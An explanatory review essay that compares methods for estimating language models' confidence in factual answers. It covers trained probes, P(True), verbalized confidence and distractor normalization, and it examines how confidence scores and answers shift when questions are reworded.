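The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. For a given confidence threshold, precision is the share of statements above it that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that are above it. Lowering the threshold traces the curve, and the area under it is 1 if every true statement ranks above every false one. A random order gives an area roughly equal to the share of true items, so chance level is 0.5 for the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 for the questions. The area depends only on the order of the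 confidences, so it measures discrimination, not calibration.

On statements, the probe had an area above 0.9 for most models, about 0.3 more than sequence probability on average. Only the stated confidence of Mistral 7B Instruct came close to the probe. On questions, even the best probe's area was about 0.1 lower, and the other methods were near or below chance, except on Falcon-40B Instruct.

The comparison favored the probe, which had trained on 54,000 statements from the same collection, while the other methods had no training at all. When the researchers turned PopQA's questions and answers into statements, the same probe's area under the curve fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81. For P(IK), "sequence probability" meant the probability of the question's words, which measures how unusual the question is, so we can't infer much about the probability of an answer from the poor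 result. The false statements were also fairly easy to spot. One can guess from his name that Victor Hugo wasn't born in China, and a random swap will seldom produce a popular misconception like the one about Sydney.

Mahaut and colleagues expected the gap between probes and methods such as stated confidence to narrow as models improved, but left open whether prompting could ever extract all the information in the activations. There is some sign of a narrower gap on ordinary questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simple probe that compares an answer's activations with the averages for right and wrong answers. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.97 on three ordinary sets of questions and claims, and P(True)'s was between 0.93 and 0.95. The probe was clearly better only on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, where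 it scored 0.93 and P(True) scored 0.48.

Agreement has done better too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three methods on 842 questions with small Qwen2.5 models. Agreement among ten samples had a Brier score of 0.147, against 0.152 for a probe and 0.171 for stated confidence. (They had trained the probe to predict whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer was right, which put it at a disadvantage.)

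### Steady over the dataset, unsteady for single facts

To test the effect of wording, Mahaut and colleagues used Mixtral to write ten paraphrases of each statement and question. They removed repeats and kept a paraphrase only if a second model classified it and the original as implying each other. This left about eight per item. For example, "Michie Mee is a actress by profession" became "Acting is the profession of Michie Mee".

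They then made ten versions of each test set, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase per item, and scored every method on all ten without retraining the probe or changing the prompts. The scores varied by 5 to 10 percentage points. The probe for P(IK) was the most affected, but the standard deviation of its scores across versions was at most about 3 points.

For the other measurement, they computed the standard deviation of the probe's P(True) over the paraphrases of each statement. They used only the probe because it was the best method. The standard deviation was close to zero for many facts, but for many others it was large, up to 0.5, with a few cases near 0.7. Falcon-7B Instruct had the most variation and the original Mistral 7B the least.

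On a scale from 0 to 1 these values are extreme. With eight paraphrases the standard deviation is largest when four have confidence 0 and four have confidence 1:

√(8 × 0.5² / 7) ≈ 0.53

A value of 0.5 means that the probe gives the claim a probability near 1 in about half of its wordings and near 0 in the rest. A value of 0.7 is possible only for a fact with two wordings, one scored near 1 and the other near 0, so those few cases are weak evidence.

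The scores for the whole dataset can stay this steady even when confidence in single facts varies, because rewording raises confidence in some facts and lowers it in others, and the changes can cancel out. Suppose 100 true and 100 false statements are each worded in ten ways, making ten sets of 200. In every set, the probe gives 0.9 to 80 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones, and 0.1 to the rest, so it misjudges 40 statements. It could misjudge the same 40 in every set, or it could misjudge every statement in two of its ten wordings.

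| | Same 40 errors in every set | Errors move around |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall in each set | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Standard deviation for each fact | 0 | 0.34 |
| Errors after averaging the ten wordings | 40 | 0 |

No score computed on one set of wordings at a time can distinguish between the following two cases. In the first, the model's confidence in each fact is the same for every wording, so paraphrasing reveals none of the 40 errors in its 200 judgments. In the second, averaging over paraphrases corrects every error.

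Real models probably lie somewhere in between, and where they lie matters a lot. Mahaut and colleagues could have tested this by grouping the facts by standard deviation and checking how often the probe judged each group correctly, but neither the paper nor its appendices report such a test. If a fact has a standard deviation near 0.5, the probe must be wrong in roughly half of its wordings. The probe does much better than that overall, so it must be right more often on the remaining facts. But we can't calculate from this how many of the stable facts the probe misjudges in every wording.

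The study's results for translations were also mixed. Probes trained only on English had an area under the curve of 0.73 to 0.91 on French statements and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones, which suggests that the models represent truth in partly the same way across languages. But for individual statements, the rank correlation between English and French confidences ranged from 0.65 to 0.92, and between English and Polish from 0.35 to 0.87.

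This correlation can be high even when many statements change rank considerably between the two languages. Suppose half the statements are true, and the probe ranks every true statement above every false one in both languages. The rank correlation is then 0.75 even if the order within each half is random.

### Unstable knowledge or a noisy probe

Mahaut and colleagues take the swings in confidence as evidence that the models encode some facts unstably and depend too much on how a sentence is worded. But the scores come from a probe that they trained once, on the original wordings. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish a model's confidence from the estimator used to measure it in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. When the scores for two equivalent prompts differ, the cause may be the model or the estimator.

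It's easy to see how a probe could produce such swings by itself. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum of the activations h, and the confidence follows from the score:

s = w · h + b, confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose that rewording a claim shifts the part of h that represents the sentence's form by d, but doesn't change the part that represents whether the claim is true. If the probe has learned to put some weight on sentence form, its score changes by w · d. If the score falls from 2 to −2, the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.12, even though the model's representation of the fact is the same. Rewording can also change the confidence of Mahaut's probe, which had three layers.

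Some of the variation may be justified, because the paraphrases aren't all exact. One calls Michie Mee "an artist who acts for a living", which adds a detail. Another changes a question about Louis Renault's city of birth into one about the metropolis where he made his appearance.

Several later results support the suspicion about probes. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, whether the sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, probes on very early layers beat chance, but in 9 of 11 cases a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well. Probes on deeper layers did better than the word classifier, so the activations held information that it missed. But a probe that relies partly on the question's vocabulary will give different results when the vocabulary changes.

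*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that common probes for sorting statements into true and false find directions in the activations that partly follow truth and partly follow features that tend to accompany it. A probe of a different design performed better on new material, so some of the noise is avoidable.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the worst failure under actual paraphrase. It looked for a direction marking honesty in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions worded as in training, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The result shows that a near-perfect score on the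 original wordings doesn't guarantee a good score on paraphrases, although a direction for honesty in such unusual models isn't an estimate of factual confidence.

The best evidence that the problem lies partly in the model, not just in the probe, comes from retraining probes on altered statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, then trained new probes on each altered version. In ten models from four families, the new probes still generally separated true from false less well as the text became more surprising to the model. Retraining should have prevented this if the only problem were a probe fitted to the old wording.

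P(True), which needs no trained probe, also declined. On simple statements with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it fell more steeply than the probes did. The decline was no less steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly, so a correct answer to the standard wording did not indicate a more robust representation.

Negation was an exception. Earlier probes trained on plain statements had failed on negated ones, but when Haller's team trained a probe on negated statements, performance was about the same as on the originals. The model's internal representations therefore contained information that the earlier probes had failed to detect.

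I would give these results a good deal of weight, but they don't settle the matter for ordinary paraphrases.

The paper acknowledges that typos and Yoda's syntax are far from how people reword a question. A typo in a name can also remove information that any reader would need. The study measured how well probes did over whole datasets, not how much the confidence in one fact varied.

Sampling can measure confidence without a probe. Matta and colleagues took 1,500 facts in two wordings each, drew 16 answers per wording from a Qwen reasoning model, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. This confidence differed by 0.163 on average between the two wordings. Some of that difference is chance, because two batches of 16 would differ by about 0.13 on average even if the true share were 0.7 under both wordings. Confidences close to 1 shifted by as little as 0.025, but such scores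 can hardly move at all. For this reason, Xia and colleagues also check that a score changes when the meaning changes.

A paraphrase control by Cho and colleagues looks much more reassuring. They took a right and a wrong answer to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and made four more versions of each answer by adding "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put," to the start. In the activations of Qwen2-7B, the variance between right and wrong answers was 4,224, about 17 times the variance of 243 between versions of the same answer. A probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. Their probes for this model scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on new questions without rewording, so the added phrases barely affected the probe's performance.

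This is a weak test, though. An opening phrase leaves the answer unchanged, including its last word, and the probe reads the activations at the last token. The researchers also measured the variances in a few directions chosen because they separate right answers from wrong ones, which favours a high ratio. And a ratio pooled over all the answers can't show whether some individual answers flipped.

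A better experiment would train a probe on many natural paraphrases of some facts, then measure how much its confidence varies across paraphrases of other facts. Less variation would mean that much of the original variation came from the probe, while similar variation would strengthen the case that the model encodes facts unstably. Cho's results on transfer suggest that varied training can make a large difference. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets, while training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. None of these studies ran the paraphrase experiment, so Mahaut's standard deviations are best read as the combined instability of the model and the probe.

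### Whether the numbers are the model's confidence

The argument so far has assumed that the model has a confidence that the probe can measure, accurately or not. Keeling and Street (2024) question this assumption in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence, and usually think of it as a mental state that helps to explain behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute credences to language models, they generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that such credences exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if the credences exist, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

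A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but that is not enough to show that the model has beliefs. For example, if a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from those desires. Even a belief-like representation might not come in degrees.

Their argument about output probabilities depends on wording. Suppose we define a model's credence in a claim as the probability it gives to "Yes", "sure" and other affirming words, divided by the total probability of all words that affirm or deny the claim. This definition leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% for "Yes" with 12% for "probably" into one number.

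A model can give different probabilities for the same fact when asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and it would be arbitrary to call one of them the model's credence. Keeling and Street grant that one might combine the results from many wordings, but they want an independent reason to think the combined result would track a credence.

Keeling and Street accept that calibrated numbers are enough for predicting whether an answer is right. But they argue that many researchers also want models to report their own state honestly, which takes more than imitating a well-calibrated speaker. Matta and colleagues use coherent credences only as a standard, without assuming that any model meets it.

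An older tradition, common in economics, defines credences by the choices an agent makes. Ghosh and colleagues ran a test that fits this definition, though they had a different purpose. Their models could answer a question for one point if right and minus two if wrong, or pass for zero, so answering scores better on average than passing when the chance of being right is above two thirds. When asked for a number instead, the models stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those cases. Over all the cases, the rank correlation between the stated number and the decision to answer was −0.07, so for these small models the two can hardly measure the same underlying confidence.

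## Confidence scores that stay stable but ignore the answer

A method's confidence in a fact should not jump when someone rewords it, but a method can also produce stable scores by ignoring the answer. A program that printed 0.7 after every answer would pass any paraphrase test. To rule this out, evaluators also have to change the answer's meaning and check whether the confidence changes.

Xia and colleagues did this for ten confidence methods on 11 models. Most were instruction-tuned open models from 2024, with 7 to 123 billion parameters. The others were two small reasoning models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could run only five of the methods on GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't expose its internals. They tested the models on 1,000 short factual questions from each of four datasets (Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA), and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were right and which meant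 the same thing.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence over rewordings of the prompt, and stability is the same measure for rewordings of the answer. To measure robustness, the researchers kept the question fixed and varied only the instruction before it, for example "Answer the question as short as possible" or "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". They kept only the instructions that led to an equivalent answer (64% on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA). This probably removed some of the cases where the model was least consistent, so the robustness scores may be too high.

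For stability, the model answers each question ten times, and GPT-4o sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Only the largest group, L, counts.

Sensitivity compares L with the smallest group, S. Let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group A and an answer from group B. Then

sensitivity = average over questions of |D(L, S) − D(L, L)|

Subtracting D(L, L) is meant to remove differences that come from wording alone. Suppose a method gives 0.9 to "Canberra", 0.8 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney". The standard deviation within the Canberra group is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. D(L, S) is the average of 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.55. D(L, L) is 0.05 rather than 0.1 because the formula also pairs each answer with itself. Sensitivity is therefore 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

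### An estimator that knows only the difficulty

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show why calibration and discrimination aren't enough. They drew a difficulty between 0 and 1 for each of 100,000 imaginary questions and generated ten answers to each. On a question with difficulty 0.3, every answer had a 70% chance of being right. They then scored four ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence given to each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
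|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The chance of success on that question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with 1 likelier on easy questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The difficulty-only estimator in the second row never uses the answer, yet it scores well on everything except sensitivity. It is calibrated because, for example, 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are right. Its AUROC is high because right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones mostly from hard questions. If difficulties are spread evenly, the AUROC is exactly 5/6.

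If a model answers the same question "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times, the difficulty-only estimator gives 0.5 to all ten answers, so it can't help anyone choose between the two cities. Such an estimator can't show whether a particular answer is right, but it would still be a good guide to which questions to look up, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice.

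### What the ten methods scored

The ten methods include sequence probability, averaged here over the tokens of the answer, and a variant called "boosted probability". Platt scaling adjusts the sequence probability using a curve with two fitted constants. The attention and hidden-state scores each reduce the network's internal numbers to one figure, then convert it to a probability. SAPLMA is a trained probe that uses the activations at the last token of the answer, while P(IK) uses those at the last token of the question. Calib1 is a separate small language model trained to judge question-answer pairs.

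These are the averages for the instruction-tuned models on PopQA, the hardest of the four sets:

| Method | Trained on marked answers | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | no | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Boosted probability | no | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Sequence probability | no | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| P(True) | no | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
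| Platt scaling | yes | 0.26 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| P(IK) | yes | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Calib1 | yes | 0.08 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Attention score | yes | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hidden-state score | yes | 0.05 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Every method has a stability of at least 0.99, while the calibration error (ECE) ranges from 0.05 to 0.59. Stability alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one method to another. The methods with low calibration error had all been given answers from the same four question sets, marked right or wrong.

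P(IK)'s results almost exactly match those of the simulated difficulty-only estimator. The attention and hidden-state scores are closer to the simulated estimator that always gives 0.5. They are well calibrated but can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Verbalized confidence also has a stability of 1.00 on SciQ, the easiest set, but its ECE there is 0.14 instead of 0.59. The models' accuracy differs by nearly 50 percentage points between the two sets. The simplest explanation is that the models give similarly high confidence scores on both, so the ECE mostly reflects how often their answers are right.

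Confidence in some answers varied much more than average. When asked where oxidation occurs, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "the anode" under all ten instructions, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. Mistral's verbalized confidence flipped in the same way on a question about titanium. Verbalized confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Its robustness was 0.986 when the researchers varied the instruction for answering, and 0.913 when they varied the request for a confidence, for instance by asking for a phrase such as "highly likely" instead of a number. The average standard deviation was therefore about six times as large when they varied the confidence request.

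The correlations over all the methods and models show much the same pattern. Ignoring ties, they imply that when two combinations of method and model are compared on the same questions, the more stable one has the lower ECE about 57% of the time and the *lower* AUROC about 62% of the time. It is also less sensitive about 90% of the time. These figures compare methods and models, so they don't show whether stable confidence on a particular question is a good sign.

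The stability figures need some caution too. For sequence probability on TriviaQA, the paper gives 0.92 for all models, but 0.99 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.96 for the reasoning models. These figures are inconsistent, because an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The real differences in stability between methods may therefore be larger than the PopQA figures suggest.

If a confidence score changes when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, at least one of the scores is wrong. On a question about which lens is thicker at its edges, SAPLMA gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave". (The two answers end in different words, and SAPLMA uses only the last token.) Both should get the same confidence, so at least one score is off by 0.465 or more, whether or not the answer is correct. A stable score shows only that the wording of the answer has little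 effect on it, which is equally true of a good estimator, one that gives every answer the same score, and one that gives high confidence to a false answer however it is worded.

### Problems with the sensitivity measure

P(IK) is computed without the answer, so two answers to the same question must get the same value. Its sensitivity of 0 follows from this, and no experiment was needed to find it. This is a fault only if someone uses P(IK) to judge individual answers.

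A more serious problem is that sensitivity uses absolute differences, so it measures how much the confidence changed but not in which direction. On the same question about the lens, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a verbalized confidence of 1.00 to the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 to both versions of the correct answer. These confidences are as wrong as possible, but they scored 1.00 on both stability and sensitivity.

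Random noise also raises measured sensitivity. In the simulation, the estimator that picked 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18 even though it ignored the answers. On PopQA, only sequence probability and P(True) scored higher than that. Scores from the simulation and PopQA aren't strictly comparable, but a sensitivity of 0.21 is weak evidence that a method responds to meaning. One should at least check that the method's stability is also high, unlike the random estimator's.

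Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. Platt scaling keeps the sequence probabilities in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but sensitivity falls from 0.21 to 0.04 because the fitted curve squeezes the values together. Sensitivity therefore doesn't measure how well a method distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Xia and colleagues partly address the question of direction by separating pairs with one right and one wrong answer from pairs where both were right or both were wrong. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.347 for the first group and 0.231 for the second, while SAPLMA had 0.270 and 0.170. This supports their claim that some methods respond to correctness, but for verbalized confidence the difference was tiny (0.089 against 0.084). P(True) also varied a good deal between two answers that were both wrong, where an ideal estimator would give low values to both.

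A signed measure would be better. It would use only questions with one right and one wrong answer, and average the confidence in the right answer minus the confidence in the wrong one. The lens question would then score −1. This measure would require knowing the right answers, though, and avoiding that requirement was part of the original measures' appeal.

The comparison also leaves out confidence based on agreement between sampled answers, on the grounds that the three measures already require several samples. This is a pity, because such a score should do well on these measures almost automatically. If seven of ten sampled answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", every Canberra answer gets 0.7 and every Sydney answer gets 0.3. The stability is then 1.00 and the sensitivity 0.40, regardless of which city is the capital.

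### Asking about the rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use other answers to correct the confidence itself rather than to grade a method. They have the model write rival answers to its own, then ask it in separate prompts how confident it is in each. They call the method DiNCo, for "distractor-normalized coherence".

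One of their examples shows why this helps. They asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 2, with a stated confidence of 100%, but the correct answer is 3. When asked separately about other numbers, it gave 100% confidence to 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 years, and 80% to 5 and 10. Rewording "2 years" probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, since nearly every number got the same confidence.

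Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility: putting a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially on subjects the model knows little about. They suppose that the stated confidence is the model's underlying confidence multiplied by a factor β, and that β is about the same for all rival answers to one question. If exactly one of the answers can be true, the underlying confidences should add up to 1. The stated ones then add up to β, and dividing by their total recovers the underlying values:

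corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in the answer and its rivals

If a model gives 0.9 to its answer and 0.8 and 0.7 to two rival answers, the total is 2.4 and the corrected confidence is 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. If it gave the rivals 0.05 and 0.02 instead, the total would be 0.97 and the corrected confidence would stay at about 0.9.

The full DiNCo method differs from this formula in three ways. First, it never divides by less than 1, because otherwise an answer with confidence 0.3 would rise to 1 if its rivals all had 0. Second, it weights each rival using a small language model that classifies whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Two rivals with the same meaning count half each, and a rival that doesn't contradict the answer hardly counts. If the rivals with 0.8 and 0.7 were two wordings of one answer, the total would be 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.35 = 1.65,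 and the corrected confidence would be 0.55. Third, it averages the corrected confidence with the agreement among sampled answers. With an agreement of 0.8, the 0.375 from the first example becomes 0.59.

The averaging is used because models don't always give the highest P(True) to the answer they are most likely to write. Qwen3-8B did so on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

The candidates need separate prompts because a model given them all at once can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency. *Wang and Stengel-Eskin* contrast their approach with *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), whose prompt for writing three wrong answers includes the correct one. For example, the model is given Paris and writes Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux. That is fine for building a test, but a user who already had the correct answer would not need a confidence score. DiNCo does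 not need the correct answer, and it still works if one of the rival answers is true.

### How well the check works

The main experiments used P(True) as the confidence to be corrected. TriviaQA served for the smaller models and SimpleQA for the larger ones. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC:

| Model | P(True) | P(True) after division | Agreement alone | Full DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
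| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.065 / 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Division improved discrimination for every model here, which temperature scaling could not have done, so the rival answers add information about which answers are right. The method also spreads the values out, which makes it much easier to choose a threshold for accepting answers. Only 67% of pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B differed in P(True), compared with 99.8% after the full correction.

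The gains were not uniform. Division can only lower a confidence, and it raised the ECE for Qwen3-32B, so it must have made some confidences too low. For Qwen3-1.7B, the full method was worse calibrated than division alone because it mixed in the poorly calibrated agreement score. On SimpleQA, plain sequence probability ranked the answers slightly better than DiNCo, with an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini.

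Somebody with only a chat window gets much less from the method. Without token probabilities, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had to ask the model for a list of rival answers and use its stated percentages. GPT-4.1's AUROC fell to 0.605, well below the 0.750 for simple agreement, although its ECE of 0.161 was still better than agreement's 0.220.

DiNCo also works on longer texts. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the ECE over individual claims fell from 0.433 for P(True) to 0.076. But one example shows how much the correction can depend on trivial details of wording. The model had a confidence of 0.49 in the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in *Chandni Chowk to China*. Its confidence in a rival claim, that she played Chandni, was 0.07, but rose to 1.00 when the same claim contained some stray asterisks. The version with asterisks accounts for about a third of the total of 1.48,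 which brought the confidence in the original claim down to 0.33. If the asterisks had made no difference, the corrected confidence would have been about 0.48. The confidence in each rival is as sensitive to wording as any other confidence, which makes the correction noisy too.

The method also depends heavily on recognizing which rival answers really conflict. Without the weights for this, division gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.358, worse than no correction. Even with them, the method can sharply lower the confidence of an answer that is only slightly vague. Asked what Carla kept in her cello case in *The Living Daylights*, the model answered "A gun", while the answer key has "A machine gun". Its P(True) was 1.00, but it gave nearly the same score to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickles, so the correction cut the confidence to 0.17. The lower score fairly reflects what the model knew,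 but it would have given a user reason to distrust an answer that was nearly right.

The check can't detect an error when the model firmly rejects every other answer. Suppose it gives "Sydney" 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.05. The total is 1, so the correction leaves Sydney at 0.95, and if every sampled answer also says Sydney, the averaging raises it to about 0.98. Wang and Stengel-Eskin anticipated this case, writing that if a model's errors were mostly firm misconceptions, the totals should look similar for right and wrong answers. For both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1, the totals were higher on average for questions the model got wrong. This suggests that in many of these errors the model would have accepted other answers too, but the average doesn't show how many were firm misconceptions like the Sydney example.

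## How often answers change when a question is reworded

Rewording a question can change a model's answer as well as its confidence. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital under one wording and Sydney under another, at least one answer is wrong, and a user can notice the disagreement without a confidence score.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how often a model's answer changes when a question is reworded. It introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as where a person was born. For example, a model should complete "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with the same television network. Graduate students checked a sample of the paraphrases and accepted 95.5% of them.

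BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible answers. It was right on the standard wording for 48.1% of the facts, on at least one wording for 65.7%, and on every wording for 29.5%.

Consistency was somewhat related to knowledge. When BERT-large was right in at least one wording, its answers agreed in 65.2% of pairs of wordings, compared with 48.1% when it was never right. But a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and only 23.1% accurate. BERT-large also gave the same wrong answer to three wordings of one question, naming Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger.

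Training a model only for consistency can make it less accurate. When Elazar's team trained BERT-base only to make similar predictions for different wordings, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they added ordinary training on the same sentences, consistency rose less, to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly, to 47.4%.

### Thirteen models on four sets of questions

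*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 chatbot models, which write whole answers rather than filling in single words as BERT did. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and none was newer than spring 2025. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and mathematics problems from GSM8K (school level) and MATH-500 (competition level). The models always picked the most likely next token, so that any change in an answer would come from the wording rather than random sampling.

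The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, giving it hints such as reordering the clauses or sounding more polite. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a smaller model to check that the paraphrase and the original implied each other.

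For the factual questions, four models graded each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. The researchers kept a grade only if at least three of the four agreed. They then calculated several quantities, shown here for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA:

| Quantity | Meaning | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Right on the original wording | 38.3% |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings answered correctly, averaged over questions | 37.4% |
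| Majority accuracy | "Right" is the most common outcome across wordings | 38.4% |
| Accuracy on any wording | Right at least once | 49.2% |
| Accuracy on all wordings | Right every time | 25.0% |
| Mismatch rate | Outcome on the original wording differs from the most common outcome | 13.9% |
| Mixed outcomes | At least two different outcomes across wordings | 29.7% |

The first three figures differ by only one point, but the outcome changed on about 145 of the 1,040 questions. GPT-4.1 answered roughly 398 correctly in their original wording. For 45 of these, "right" was no longer the most common outcome across paraphrases. It became the most common outcome for 46 questions that the model had missed in their original wording, so accuracy barely changed. The remaining 54 or so questions moved between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.

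GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of questions correctly in their original wording but only 25.0% correctly in every wording, so it got about a third of its original successes wrong in at least one rewording. The share of questions it got right in some wordings and wrong in others is less certain. One figure is 29.7%, but the separate rates in the paper's appendix for questions the model first got right and first missed combine to about 39%.

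The other models show the same pattern. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and mixed outcomes reached 47.6%, for the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, original and majority accuracy were both 16.9%, even though the outcome changed on 23.1% of the questions.

Larger models were generally more stable. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also more stable on average, but on SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six Qwen3 models. For the largest, the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning probably didn't help here because it can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

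### Stability without knowledge

On SimpleQA, some of the least accurate models look the most stable:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Mismatch rate | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 79.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 95.9% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Llama-3.1 8B is stable because it declined to answer nearly every question, however it was worded. That is reasonable behaviour for a model that can answer few of the questions correctly, but it isn't evidence of reliable knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini's stability is worse, because it almost always answered and most of its answers were wrong. For 81% of the questions, its most common outcome across rewordings was a wrong answer.

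These figures measure changes in outcome, such as from right to wrong, rather than changes in the answer itself. If a model gives three different wrong dates for somebody's birthday, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai's, all three are marked "wrong" and the question counts as stable. The measure therefore can't distinguish a firm misconception from a new guess each time.

For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues compared the numbers in the answers as well as whether the answers were right. On MATH-500, two randomly chosen wordings of a problem led Llama-3 8B to different outcomes 11% of the time, but to different numbers 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3% and 5%. Grading by outcome misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and a weak model has more of these because it is wrong more often.

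Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions and comparing which option a model chose. They tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions. They use "prompt multiplicity" to mean that a model's choices on individual questions change between prompts, particularly when its overall accuracy stays about the same. Their measure of this, "ambiguity", is the share of questions on which the choice changes at least once.

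On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat was right 34.8% of the time and Llama3-8B-Instruct 34.6%. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across prompts. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer between prompts on 60.5% of the questions, compared with 31.0% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore make different kinds of error, and checking several prompts would expose more of Llama2-13B-Chat's errors.

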